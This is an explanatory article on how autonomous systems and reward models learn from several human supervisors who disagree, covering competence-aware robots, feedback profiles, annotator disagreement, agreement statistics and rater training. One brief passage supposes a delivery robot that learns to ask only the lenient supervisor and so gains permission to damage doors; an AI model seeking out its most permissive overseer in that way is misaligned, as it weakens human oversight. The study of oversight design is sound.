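# Learning from several human supervisors who give inconsistent feedback

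## How an agent learns from one supervisor, and what changes with several

Many autonomous systems work under human supervision. A robot may need a person's approval before it opens a door, and a test driver may take the wheel from a self-driving car. These responses provide information about what people will accept, and a system that learns to predict them can ask for approval only when asking is worthwhile. Most methods for learning to predict them assume that the responses come from one person with settled views. In practice, several people often supervise the same system. They differ in what they notice, what they want and what they believe the system can do, so one may approve an action that another would refuse.

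A supervisor is anyone entitled to approve, refuse, correct or take over what the system does. Robotics papers also use "human authority" or "operator", and papers on language models use "annotator". Such supervision has spread from robots to AI agents that do tasks on a computer. Participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) stated, for each kind of action, whether an assistant should take it automatically, ask first or never take it. A person may want the agent to ask even before it books an airport ride that the task plainly requires. Some software already adapts to such preferences. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Hedwig, a system by Shukla and colleagues that uses developers' decisions to learn when a coding agent should ask for more input.

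### A robot that predicts its supervisor

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) studied the case of a single supervisor in detail in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*. They define a competence-aware system as an agent that learns how a person responds to its actions and uses that knowledge to plan how much to do alone. In one of their simulations, a robot delivering packages on a campus encounters crosswalks with varying traffic and doors in three colors. The robot can detect a door's color, but the colors mean different things in different buildings, so it can learn which doors it may open only from human responses.

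The system combines three models. The domain model describes the campus without any people in it. It consists of states (where the robot is and what is in front of it), actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the cost C(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The robot looks for a policy (a rule that assigns an action to every state) that reaches its goal at the lowest expected total cost. This is a stochastic shortest path problem.

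The autonomy model adds the ways a robot and a person can divide the work. Basich and colleagues use four levels of autonomy: the human performs the action, the robot asks first, the robot acts while a person watches, or the robot acts unwatched. A separate list, the autonomy profile, records which levels the robot may use for each action in each state. At first, the campus robot may use only the two lowest levels at doors and crosswalks, but it may act unwatched everywhere else.

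The third model describes the person, who can give the robot four feedback signals: approval, disapproval, an override, or no signal. Its main component is the feedback profile, λ, which gives the probability of each signal for a given situation, action and level of autonomy. The profile also depends on the level the robot used just before, because someone who has been watching for a while may react differently from someone who has just looked up. The robot does not know λ at the start, so it estimates it from its own records, using the situation, action and level as the input and the person's signal as the label. The robot also has to estimate τ, the probability that a person who takes over will bring it to a given state.

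These probabilities then enter the planning problem. At each level a different formula gives the chance that the robot ends up in state s′:

| Level of autonomy | Possible signals | Probability of reaching s′ |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Human does it | none | τ(s, a, s′) |
| 1. Ask first | approval, disapproval | λ(approval) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(disapproval) · [s = s′] |
| 2. Act while watched | override, no signal | λ(no signal) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) · τ(s, a, s′) |
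| 3. Act unwatched | none | T(s, a, s′) |

The bracket [s = s′] equals 1 if the robot stays where it was and 0 otherwise. If a supervisor approves 80% of requests to open a certain door, and the robot succeeds in 95% of its attempts, then at level 1 the robot gets through with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. With probability 0.24 it stays in front of the door, usually because the supervisor refused and occasionally because the attempt failed.

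The planner therefore treats a supervisor's reluctance, like a slippery floor, as a source of uncertainty about what happens next. It weighs this uncertainty against three penalties: one for the action, one for operating at the chosen level, and one for the burden on the person who helps. If requests at a crosswalk usually fail, the robot can learn to take a detour around a parking lot.

### Competence, and why the robot needs permission to find it

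With a feedback profile in hand, the robot can compute q(s, (a, l); λ), the expected total cost of taking action a at level l and acting as well as possible afterwards. Competence is the level that minimizes this cost when the calculation uses the supervisor's true feedback profile, λᴴ:

χ(s, a) = argmin over l of q(s, (a, l); λᴴ).

This is usually the highest level the supervisor allows, but a nervous supervisor who keeps taking over can make watched operation a worse choice than asking. Level-optimality is the share of situations in which the robot uses the level that equals its competence.

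"Competence" here describes the robot and its supervisor together. Basich and colleagues stress that a supervisor who understands the robot poorly can lower that competence. Two robots that are equally good at handling doors will differ in competence if only one has a supervisor who trusts it.

The robot cannot find this level by planning alone. If it has never used a level, it has only a default guess about how the supervisor will react there, so it has to try the level to learn. Many learning programs explore by trying things at random, which could be dangerous at a busy crosswalk. Basich and colleagues therefore introduced gated exploration. The robot picks a neighboring level, favoring levels with a low expected cost, and if that level is not yet on its list, it must get the supervisor's permission to add it. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives the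 example of a car that has learned to expect very few overrides when it passes obstacles by day, with clear visibility and sparse traffic. The car then asks to do this unsupervised under those conditions.

They also prove a safety property. If the system starts with only levels that its supervisor would allow, and adds levels only by asking, it will never acquire one that the supervisor would not allow. But the proof covers only one person's limits. If several people shared the job, the system would keep a level that the most trusting of them had allowed, even when a stricter colleague came on duty.

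Given enough feedback, the system reaches full level-optimality, provided that every combination of situation and action keeps recurring and the robot can reach the best level through levels that the supervisor permits. In the campus simulation, the robot asked for approval in 45.8% of its actions during the first delivery. By delivery 150, on a fixed route, it had stopped asking, and it left 12.5% of actions to the person and performed the rest unwatched. It used the right level in almost all the states it could still reach but in only about 90% of all states, because it no longer visited many of the others. When the route changed at random each time, the robot needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses to use the right level in close to 100% of all states. A program played the supervisor in these runs, so they show that the learning method works when its assumptions hold but provide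 little evidence about how often people satisfy those assumptions.

### One door, two supervisors

A small example shows what a second supervisor changes. Suppose that it costs 10 for a person to open a door, 2 to ask, and 1 for the robot to open it. (The 10 and the 2 match the prices of human control and of asking in the 2022 driving simulations.) After a refusal, the person opens the door. If the supervisor approves with probability p, asking has an expected cost of

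2 + p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10 = 12 − 9p.

Asking costs 3.9 with a lenient supervisor, who approves nine requests in ten, and 11.1 with a strict one, who approves one in ten. Leaving the door to the person at once costs 10, so the robot does better to ask only the lenient supervisor. In general, asking is the better option when the chance of approval, p, is above 2/9, or about 0.22.

Now both supervisors work in the building, each on duty half the time. A pooled profile is one feedback profile fitted to everyone's feedback as if it came from a single person. Here, its estimated chance of approval is 0.5.

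| Profile | Chance of approval | Cost of asking | Cost of leaving it to the person | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient supervisor | 0.9 | 3.9 | 10 | ask |
| Strict supervisor | 0.1 | 11.1 | 10 | leave it |
| Pooled | 0.5 | 7.5 | 10 | ask |

A robot with the pooled profile always asks, at an average cost of 7.5. A robot that knows who is on duty asks the lenient supervisor and leaves the door to the strict one, which lowers the average to (3.9 + 10) / 2 = 6.95, a saving of about 7%. All of the saving comes from the strict supervisor's shifts, when the first robot keeps making requests that will probably fail. The gap is wider in level-optimality, because the first robot uses the wrong level half the time.

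Disagreement between supervisors matters in this way only when the break-even point falls between their approval probabilities. If they approved with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the robot should ask either one, and knowing who was on duty would not help at this door. The effect also depends on the rota. If the lenient supervisor works less than about 15% of the time, the pooled chance of approval falls below the break-even point of 0.22 and the robot stops asking anyone. It then also stops collecting approvals and refusals, so a mistaken estimate will stay mistaken until the robot deliberately goes back to asking.

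Pooling can also mislead a robot about what people can do for it. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023), which extends the model to several operators, describes a robot whose best destination lies across icy ground next to water. An expert can steer it over the ice, but an apprentice would very likely steer it into the water. Each is available half the time, and the original system cannot tell them apart, so it estimates that human control on ice succeeds about 50% of the time. It always takes the route that avoids the ice, even when the expert is available.

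### What happens to the assumptions

The competence-aware system assumes that its feedback comes from one supervisor, that this supervisor gives nearly the same answer whenever the same situation recurs, and that the probabilities behind the answers stay stable over time. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is doubtful for anyone new to the robot, but they expect a person's responses to settle down as long as the robot's abilities do not change. To speed this up, they suggest standardized criteria for giving feedback and a training phase in which the person watches the robot work.

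Occasional mistakes by one supervisor do limited harm. In their 2022 driving simulations, Basich and colleagues used three supervisors who followed fixed rules 80%, 90% or 100% of the time and otherwise answered at random, and a fourth who began at 60% and improved by ten percentage points with each trip. The system reached full level-optimality over all reachable states with all four, although the 80% supervisor had to give roughly twice as many responses. More data reduces the effect of such mistakes because they scatter around a single usual answer. It doesn't resolve the conflict between two people with firm and opposite habits. In the door example above, more data only makes the robot more confident in its estimate of 0.5, which describes neither person.

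Basich and colleagues examined the overrides of two safety drivers in a prototype autonomous vehicle and calculated how strongly each type of override correlated with each feature of the situation. For one feature and one type of override, the correlation was −0.146 for the first driver and +0.255 for the second. They concluded that no "one-size-fits-all" feedback model exists, but their definitions and proofs cover only a single human authority. Two drivers are a very small sample, and part of the difference between them may reflect different traffic rather than different habits.

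Two years earlier, the same group's *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) had described the problem, though not as its main subject. It considers a single supervisor whose answers only look inconsistent. If a robot registers only that a door is closed, it may get 50% approvals and 50% disapprovals from a person who always approves light doors and always refuses heavy ones. The paper's method searches for the missing feature, and *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, also by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, later tested it on a physical robot that met push doors and pull doors. But the lenient and the strict supervisor would together produce the same 50–50 record. Unless the robot also records who answered, it cannot tell whether it is missing a fact about the door or the supervisors disagree.

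Basich and colleagues assume a single supervisor but briefly consider several in their discussion. They write that a deployed system may well receive feedback from people who differ in their perspectives, their preferences or their understanding of what it can do. They suggest four remedies. Supervisors could first complete training on the system's capabilities, and they could all use the same standardized feedback criteria. Alternatively, the system could maintain a distribution over feedback profiles instead of a single profile, or learn a different profile for each person.

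The paper proposed these remedies but did not test them. Its experiments used one simulated human, who gave a random signal 5% of the time. The training phase and the common criteria came from the group's earlier work, where they were meant to help one person form stable expectations. The experiments don't show whether the training and criteria would also make several people consistent with one another.

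In the door example, a separate profile for each person can lower the cost to 6.95 at best, because it takes the strict supervisor's refusals as given. If that supervisor merely underrates the robot, training the supervisor could lower the cost much further. With two supervisors who each approve nine times in ten, it would be 3.9 on every shift. But the strict supervisor may have noticed that the robot damages the door, which the example doesn't count as a cost. In that case, the lenient supervisor needs the training, and a robot that had learned to ask only the lenient one would have learned to get permission to damage the door.

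### Comparisons and reward models

Much of the evidence on inconsistent supervisors comes from training language models, where the usual feedback is a choice between two outputs. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function R that scores outputs to predict which ones people prefer. The standard formula, which *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) traces to Bradley and Terry's work of 1952, gives the probability that a person prefers output a to output b as exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2.2 points means a chance of about 90%. Developers adjust R until it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that only the differences between scores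 matter, so adding 5 to every score would change no prediction. The method usually makes the same assumption as the delivery robot. According to *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026), it assumes a single reward function for everyone, although preferences may vary between annotators. If half the annotators choose output a with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, the two outputs get equal scores, and the reward model predicts an even chance even though the annotators have strong preferences.

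## Why supervisors disagree, and how to tell the causes apart

Supervisors give conflicting feedback for at least five reasons. They make careless mistakes, such as approving a request without reading it. The situations they judge may differ in a way the agent doesn't record, such as the weight of a door. Supervisors may have different information, for example when one stands next to the robot and another watches through a camera that doesn't show the wet floor. They may have different preferences, such as whether to accept a scratched door for a faster delivery. They may also disagree about what the robot can do.

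Slips and unrecorded features can make even a single supervisor look inconsistent, and an unrecorded feature may be unrelated to the agent's task. In *Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that waits for oncoming traffic before passing an obstacle. The person in the car may take over because other vehicles are queuing behind. The queue doesn't affect whether the car can pass safely, so a designer would have little reason to include it in the planning model.

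### One record, three explanations

As explained earlier, a robot that gets approval at half of all closed doors may be failing to record the doors' weight, or its supervisors may disagree. The supervisors may also be answering at random. For simplicity, suppose here that when supervisors disagree, half of them approve every door and the other half refuse every door.

The earlier door example shows why the cause of disagreement matters. Asking costs 7.5 on average when supervisors approve half the requests. If their answers depend on the door's weight, a robot that records weight can ask only about light doors, at a cost of 2 + 1 = 3, and leave heavy ones to a person, at a cost of 10. With equal numbers of each, the average falls to 6.5. If the supervisors follow opposite rules, recording who is on duty saves the same amount, but recording weight doesn't help. If the answers are random, neither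 record helps.

A few simple checks separate the three explanations:

| Check | Random answers | Unrecorded weight | Opposite rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one person twice about the same door | 50% match | 100% match | 100% match |
| Ask two people, drawn at random from a large group, about the same door | 50% match | 100% match | 50% match |
| Sort the answers by supervisor | everyone approves about half | everyone approves about half | each person approves all or none |
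| Sort the answers by weight | half approved in each group | all light doors approved, no heavy ones | half approved in each group |

Real records mix these causes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the error in a label into three parts, ε = β + ρ + σ, where β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, and σ is noise that varies from one session to the next. Estimating them separately requires several annotators to judge the same items, and some to judge an item more than once. The formula is a simplification, since it can describe a supervisor who is strict about everything but not one who is strict only about heavy doors.

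### What an anonymous record hides

Many systems keep one answer per case and drop the name of the person who gave it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved how little such a record reveals. They study forced choices between two options, coded as +1 and −1. Each person has an average answer m to a given question, somewhere between these values. Three quantities then describe the group:

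- μ, the mean of m, is the group's overall leaning.
- τ, the variance of m between people, measures stable disagreement.
- α is the share of responses that express no strict preference, such as a tie or an abstention, and that the forced choice turns into a coin flip.

Anonymous answers determine μ but not the other two. An even split may come from people who all waver, from two groups with firm, opposite preferences, or from people who have no preference. More anonymous answers will not distinguish these cases, because all three produce the same record.

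We can estimate τ by asking supervisors the same question more than once. Saravanan and colleagues show that the chance that two randomly drawn people disagree, minus the chance that one person contradicts an earlier answer, equals τ/2. If half the supervisors approve with probability 0.9 and half with 0.1, one person's two answers conflict with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and two randomly drawn people's answers conflict with probability 0.5. The difference is 0.32, so τ is 0.64. If everyone flipped a coin, both probabilities would be 0.5 and τ would be 0.

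Letting people abstain reveals α directly. Saravanan and colleagues used simulations to test whether a program could correctly choose between averaging out noise, personalizing, and asking for more information. The program reliably recognized all three cases only when people answered the same question more than once and could abstain. The simulated people satisfied the theory's assumptions, including that a person's second answer is independent of the first once their leaning is known. Real supervisors may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more settled than they are.

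This proof concerns unlinked answers to a single question, so methods that infer kinds of supervisor from anonymous data need further assumptions or several answers from each person. Keeping identifiers is an easy precaution. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found differences between annotators that recurred across items and that anonymous data would not have shown. It also found that much of the apparent conflict between one annotator and the others came from blanks, because that annotator supplied a core emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items. A robot that acts while a person watches faces a similar problem, because a supervisor who gives no signal may be content or may have looked away.

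### Searching for a missing feature

A robot can look for unrecorded features without asking anyone more questions. Basich and colleagues developed a method for this in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*. They divide the information available to the robot into active features, which its planning model uses, and inactive features, which it could use but doesn't. Leaving features out keeps planning manageable, since each added feature multiplies the number of states.

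The method starts from states in which the robot predicts feedback poorly. A state is indiscriminate if, for at least one action, no feedback signal has a predicted probability above 1 − δ. The designer must choose a tolerance δ between ε and 1 − 1/|Σ|, where ε is the small share of noise expected in the supervisor's answers and |Σ| is the number of possible signals. To avoid reacting to chance, the robot considers only state-action pairs it has encountered at least 30 times.

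It then looks for a discriminator, an inactive feature or set of features that would improve its predictions:

1. The robot picks an indiscriminate state and splits its feedback records, using 75% for training and 25% for validation.
2. It computes how strongly each value of each inactive feature correlates with each feedback signal. A feature's score is the average, over its values, of the strongest correlation in either direction.
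3. It trains a new feedback profile that includes the best-scoring candidate.
4. It tests the new profile on the validation records. If accuracy rises by at least a set amount, and no other state becomes indiscriminate as a result, the robot adds the feature permanently.

If doors were only light or heavy and the supervisor were perfectly consistent, "light" would correlate with approval at +1 and "heavy" at −1. Door size would therefore score 1, while a color unrelated to size would score close to 0.

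The paper reports a tolerance of δ = 0.95, which does not fit its definition of δ. With four signals, δ must be below 0.75. A value of 0.95 would flag a state only if all four signals had probabilities of at most 0.05, which is impossible because the probabilities add up to 1. Basich and colleagues may have meant a required confidence of 0.95, which corresponds to δ = 0.05. That would work in their simulation, where the supervisor's usual signal has a probability of about 0.96 because 5% of signals are random. Their follow-up paper, *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, also reports a tolerance of 0.95.

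In the experiment, the campus delivery robot at first recorded only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The simulated supervisor also considered visibility at crosswalks, the size of doors, and whether they opened by pushing or pulling. To make the search harder, Basich and colleagues added misleading clues. In one building, for example, a door's color always corresponded to its size. The researchers ran each experiment ten times.

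When the start and destination changed at random, the improved system reached nearly 100% level-optimality, while a standard system, which could not add features, gained only a few percent. When every delivery followed the same task, the standard system stayed below 40% on the states it visited, despite collecting over 100 more responses than the improved one. The improved system also had trouble in the fixed task because it crossed only one crosswalk, so its records didn't vary enough to reveal what mattered there.

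These results depend on a supervisor whose reasons are on the robot's list. Basich and colleagues prove that the method eventually removes all indiscriminate states, provided that the robot has access to every feature the person uses, that the person is consistent, and that each situation keeps recurring. Outside a simulation, the first condition is hard to meet. In their data from two safety drivers, most features correlated only weakly with overrides, and Basich and colleagues took this as a sign of how difficult it is to list everything that people respond to. (They write that no correlation exceeded 0.4 in size, but their table includes one of −0.549.)

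### When the missing feature is a person

If the robot doesn't record which supervisor gave each response, a search for missing features can make a difference between supervisors look like a fact about the world. Suppose the lenient supervisor approves 90% of requests and works 90% of the morning shifts and 10% of the evening shifts. The strict supervisor approves 10% of requests and works the remaining shifts. The robot gets approval for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of its requests in the morning and 18% in the evening. Adding time of day to the robot's model raises its accuracy from 50% to 82%.

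Validation would not catch the mistake, because the held-out records come from the same rota. The follow-up paper requires a new profile to have a Matthews correlation (a measure of how well predictions match outcomes, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) above 0.5 and at least 0.05 above the old one. Time of day would score 0.64 here. Basich and colleagues included it among the available features in that paper, as a legitimate stand-in for pedestrian traffic. If the two supervisors in the example swapped shifts, the robot's predictions would be wrong 82% of the time.

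Including the supervisor's identity among the inactive features would help, because identity would predict 90% of the answers, more than time of day does. But identity can also mislead if the supervisors judge different doors. If one works only in a building with heavy doors and the other only in a building with light ones, the robot will learn that the first is strict, although both may follow the same rule. The robot can separate the effect of the supervisor from the effect of the door only if both supervisors judge some of the same doors.

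### Information, preferences or beliefs

Even if the robot knows who gave each answer and repeats its questions, a stable difference between two people may come from what they know, what they want or what they expect of the robot. Once the robot has asked, the penalty is 9 lower if it opens the door than if a person does. A supervisor who expects damage with probability b, and assigns damage a penalty of v, should refuse to let the robot open the door when b × v is more than 9.

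| Supervisor | Expected chance of damage | Cost of damage | Expected cost | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5% | 20 | 1 | approve |
| Ben | 50% | 20 | 10 | refuse |
| Cleo | 5% | 200 | 10 | refuse |

Ben and Cleo leave identical records. If the true chance of damage is 5%, Ben has a false belief, which training might correct, while Cleo simply cares more about doors. A robot could tell them apart by asking for a risk estimate as well as permission. To test whether Ben knows something the others don't, it could show all three the same view of the door and ask again. Basich and colleagues were investigating a related idea, in which a supervisor could signal a lack of knowledge or confidence so that the robot would gather more information before acting.

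Asking supervisors to explain their choices is less reliable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then justify the choice. In 200 trials, participants were secretly shown the response they had rejected when they were asked for a justification. They didn't notice in 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected text. One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the rejected response as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet. The two responses weren't shown side by side at that stage, so people may simply have forgotten the wording, and their original choices may have been sound. Even so, a plausible reason given afterwards is weak evidence of what produced the choice.

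### Measuring agreement

Two people who approve most requests will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The formula, as *Aligned Machine* (2026) gives it, is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that two supervisors judge the same 100 doors:

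| | Second approves | Second refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approves | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First refuses | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 doors, so Pₒ is 0.70. They would both approve by chance with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and both refuse by chance with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so Pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40.

Different causes of disagreement can produce the same low kappa. Two supervisors who decide by flipping coins agree half the time, as expected by chance, so their kappa is 0. If a lenient supervisor approves a random 90% of doors and a strict one approves a random 10%, they agree on 18% of doors, which is also the rate expected by chance, so their kappa is 0 too. Kappa's correction for chance uses each person's own approval rate, which removes the difference in strictness that a robot needs to know about. In the case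 of light and heavy doors, the supervisors agree about every door, so their kappa is 1, although the robot's record looks random.

High agreement can also be misleading. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that annotators may agree because they all misread a concept or follow an unclear instruction in the same way. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts a study of television violence whose researchers focused on getting coders to agree. The coders did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

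Kappa can also compare one person's judgments with each other, which is more useful for finding the causes of disagreement. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had annotators judge texts on individual qualities and overall. For six of seven annotators, the kappa between their overall preference and the quality that best matched it ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. They often disagreed with one another because they prioritized different qualities, such as clarity or emotional immediacy. Random answers would not produce such patterns, so this is good evidence that the annotators had different preferences.

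### Causes of disagreement in language-model feedback

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why annotators prefer different outputs, using two datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs of responses, with four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair). Annotators disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. Agreement was low, with kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, using a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily.

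They then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes. A pair could have several, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
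| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect annotators' individual preferences rather than mistakes. Their figures support only the weaker claim that the disputed responses often differed in length or style, which gives people something to disagree about. The figures don't show that the same people would make the same choice again. When three of the researchers independently labeled the causes of disagreement, their kappas were only 0.59 and 0.58, so the classification was also uncertain.

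Taxonomies from 2026 focus more on how the answers are produced. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers, and identified five sources of trouble. In their terms, an error means the annotator did not follow the instructions. Ambiguity means the instructions do not determine the answer, and impossibility means the data do not. Subjectivity means the answer depends on personal values or beliefs. Identity problems arise when the wrong kind of annotator does the work, such as an AI system in a task meant to collect human preferences.

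Each source of disagreement needs a different response. Retraining supervisors can reduce errors, and better written rules can reduce ambiguity, but neither supplies information missing from the data. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although withholding pay does not make an ambiguous task clearer.

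In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotator, and by whether the variation is systematic or random. A model can learn only from systematic variation. They warn against using demographic groups as a shortcut, because group membership matters for judgments of toxic language, for example, but does not consistently explain differences in less socially charged tasks.

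Studies of annotators are less useful for understanding disagreements that come from different beliefs about what the system can do. Annotators usually judge a finished output, but someone who approves a robot's request has to predict what the robot will do next.

### Answers without a preference

Asking the same person twice is the most direct check for unstable answers, but researchers seldom do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found such a test in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing. The available results suggest that answers are quite unstable. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same AI responses again after three days and preferred the same one in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference had been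 only slight, they did so in 58.6%. Judgments with a clearer standard may be steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale gave exactly the same rating again in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the kind of similarity.

Instability on this scale could explain a lot of disagreement between people. Suppose four annotators have the same preferences, and each picks the more popular response with probability 0.8. Each would contradict an earlier choice 32% of the time, as in the three-day test, and all four would agree on only about 41% of pairs. At least one would disagree on the other 59%, which is more than the 39% in MultiPref. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and the MultiPref figure leaves out many weak preferences.

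Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some recorded preferences are not preferences. They draw on decades of survey research, which found that people answer questions they have no opinion on, often to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. They distinguish four kinds of answer. A non-attitude has no preference behind it. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A measurement artifact comes from a faulty task or a misunderstanding. A genuine preference stays much the same across occasions and wordings.

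Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people scored AI responses or the harmfulness of requests. In the first, PRISM, they found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These percentages cover only answers already selected for being inconsistent, so 57% is not the share of non-attitudes in all feedback. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of which content could support a real preference.

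In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 such comparisons, the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request that was worded differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a better statistical model could account for only some of this variation. For constructed preferences, they accept that choosing one response in 75% of contexts shows a weak preference, which a model can learn. But they argue that non-attitudes contain nothing to learn, and that a model should not learn answers that depend on wording or order. Consistency checks also miss annotators who each interpret a word consistently but differ from one another on its meaning. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it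 to mean emotionally supportive, both will pass the check while answering different questions.

Signs of hesitation may help identify weak preferences without repeating every question. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses. Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread the text, while those who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed more often.

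Discarding unstable answers can shift the overall judgment. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the other half, and removing highly inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

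## Training supervisors to understand the system

Supervisors who want the same outcome may still disagree because at least one of them is wrong about what the system can do. Training aims to correct such mistakes, so that people approve the actions the system performs well and refuse or take over the others. If it works, it should also make their answers more alike.

Training targets two errors that automation research calls disuse (failing to rely on a system that works) and misuse (relying on one that doesn't). *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answer questions together with an AI system, traces the terms to a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. It found 3.9% missed opportunities to use the AI's help, while the AI misled people on 1.7% of opportunities. It also cites a systematic review that found disuse more common overall, although this depends heavily on the context.

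### How each error distorts the profile

Ada and Ben both assign a damaged door a cost of 20 but disagree about how often the robot causes damage. Suppose it damages 5% of wooden doors and 75% of glass ones, and that once it has asked, letting it open the door saves 9. A well-informed supervisor would approve at wooden doors, where the expected cost of damage is 1, and refuse at glass doors, where it is 15. Ada approves every request because she expects damage at 5% of doors of either kind, and Ben refuses every request because he expects it at 50%.

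If they work equal shifts, the pooled profile gives a 50% chance of approval at both kinds of door. It contains no trace of the difference between wood and glass, which is what the robot most needs to learn. The table shows average costs per door, this time including damage:

| Arrangement | Wooden door | Glass door | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled profile: the robot always asks | 8 | 15 | 11.5 |
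| Personal profiles: it asks Ada but leaves every door to Ben | 7 | 14 | 10.5 |
| Trained supervisors: it asks at wooden doors and leaves glass ones to a person | 4 | 10 | 7 |

Learning a profile for each supervisor lowers the cost only a little, because the profiles reproduce both people's mistakes.

Both errors can also sustain themselves. Ben opens the doors by hand, so he never sees the robot succeed. Ada may notice some of the damage, but if the robot asks to work unwatched and she agrees, it will get no more feedback at those doors. The safety proof for competence-aware systems doesn't help, because Ada would let the robot do too much.

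There is some direct evidence that understanding the system better helps. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites 2019 research in which teams did better when people understood an AI system's strengths and weaknesses, even though the system was no more accurate. According to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, overconfidence and underconfidence in oneself also affect how much people rely on an agent. A supervisor who overrates their own skill with doors will refuse too often, even if they understand the robot accurately. Training should therefore let people compare the robot's results with their own.

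### Evidence from rater training

Employers have long trained managers to rate staff, and psychologists have tested the training in many experiments. The best-supported method is frame-of-reference training. A typical session may take only 45 minutes. A trainer defines the qualities participants will rate and describes weak and strong performance. Participants then rate someone in a practice video, compare their scores, and hear which scores experts gave and why.

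Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined over four times as many studies as a 1994 meta-analysis and confirmed that the method makes ratings more accurate. The gain depended on how researchers measured accuracy, and was among the largest for differential accuracy, which is how well a rater's scores follow the experts' scores from one person to the next. This is promising for a robot, whose supervisors have to tell the doors it can handle from those it can't. But differential accuracy relies on correlations, so a rater who scores everyone one point too low can still get a perfect result, and training that improves it may not make a strict supervisor any less strict.

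One theory is that this training changes raters' judgments by changing their ideas of good performance. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* found evidence consistent with this. Trained raters' ideas were closer to a reference standard than those of a control group, and raters with more accurate ideas also gave more accurate ratings. However, the link between ideas and ratings is only a correlation.

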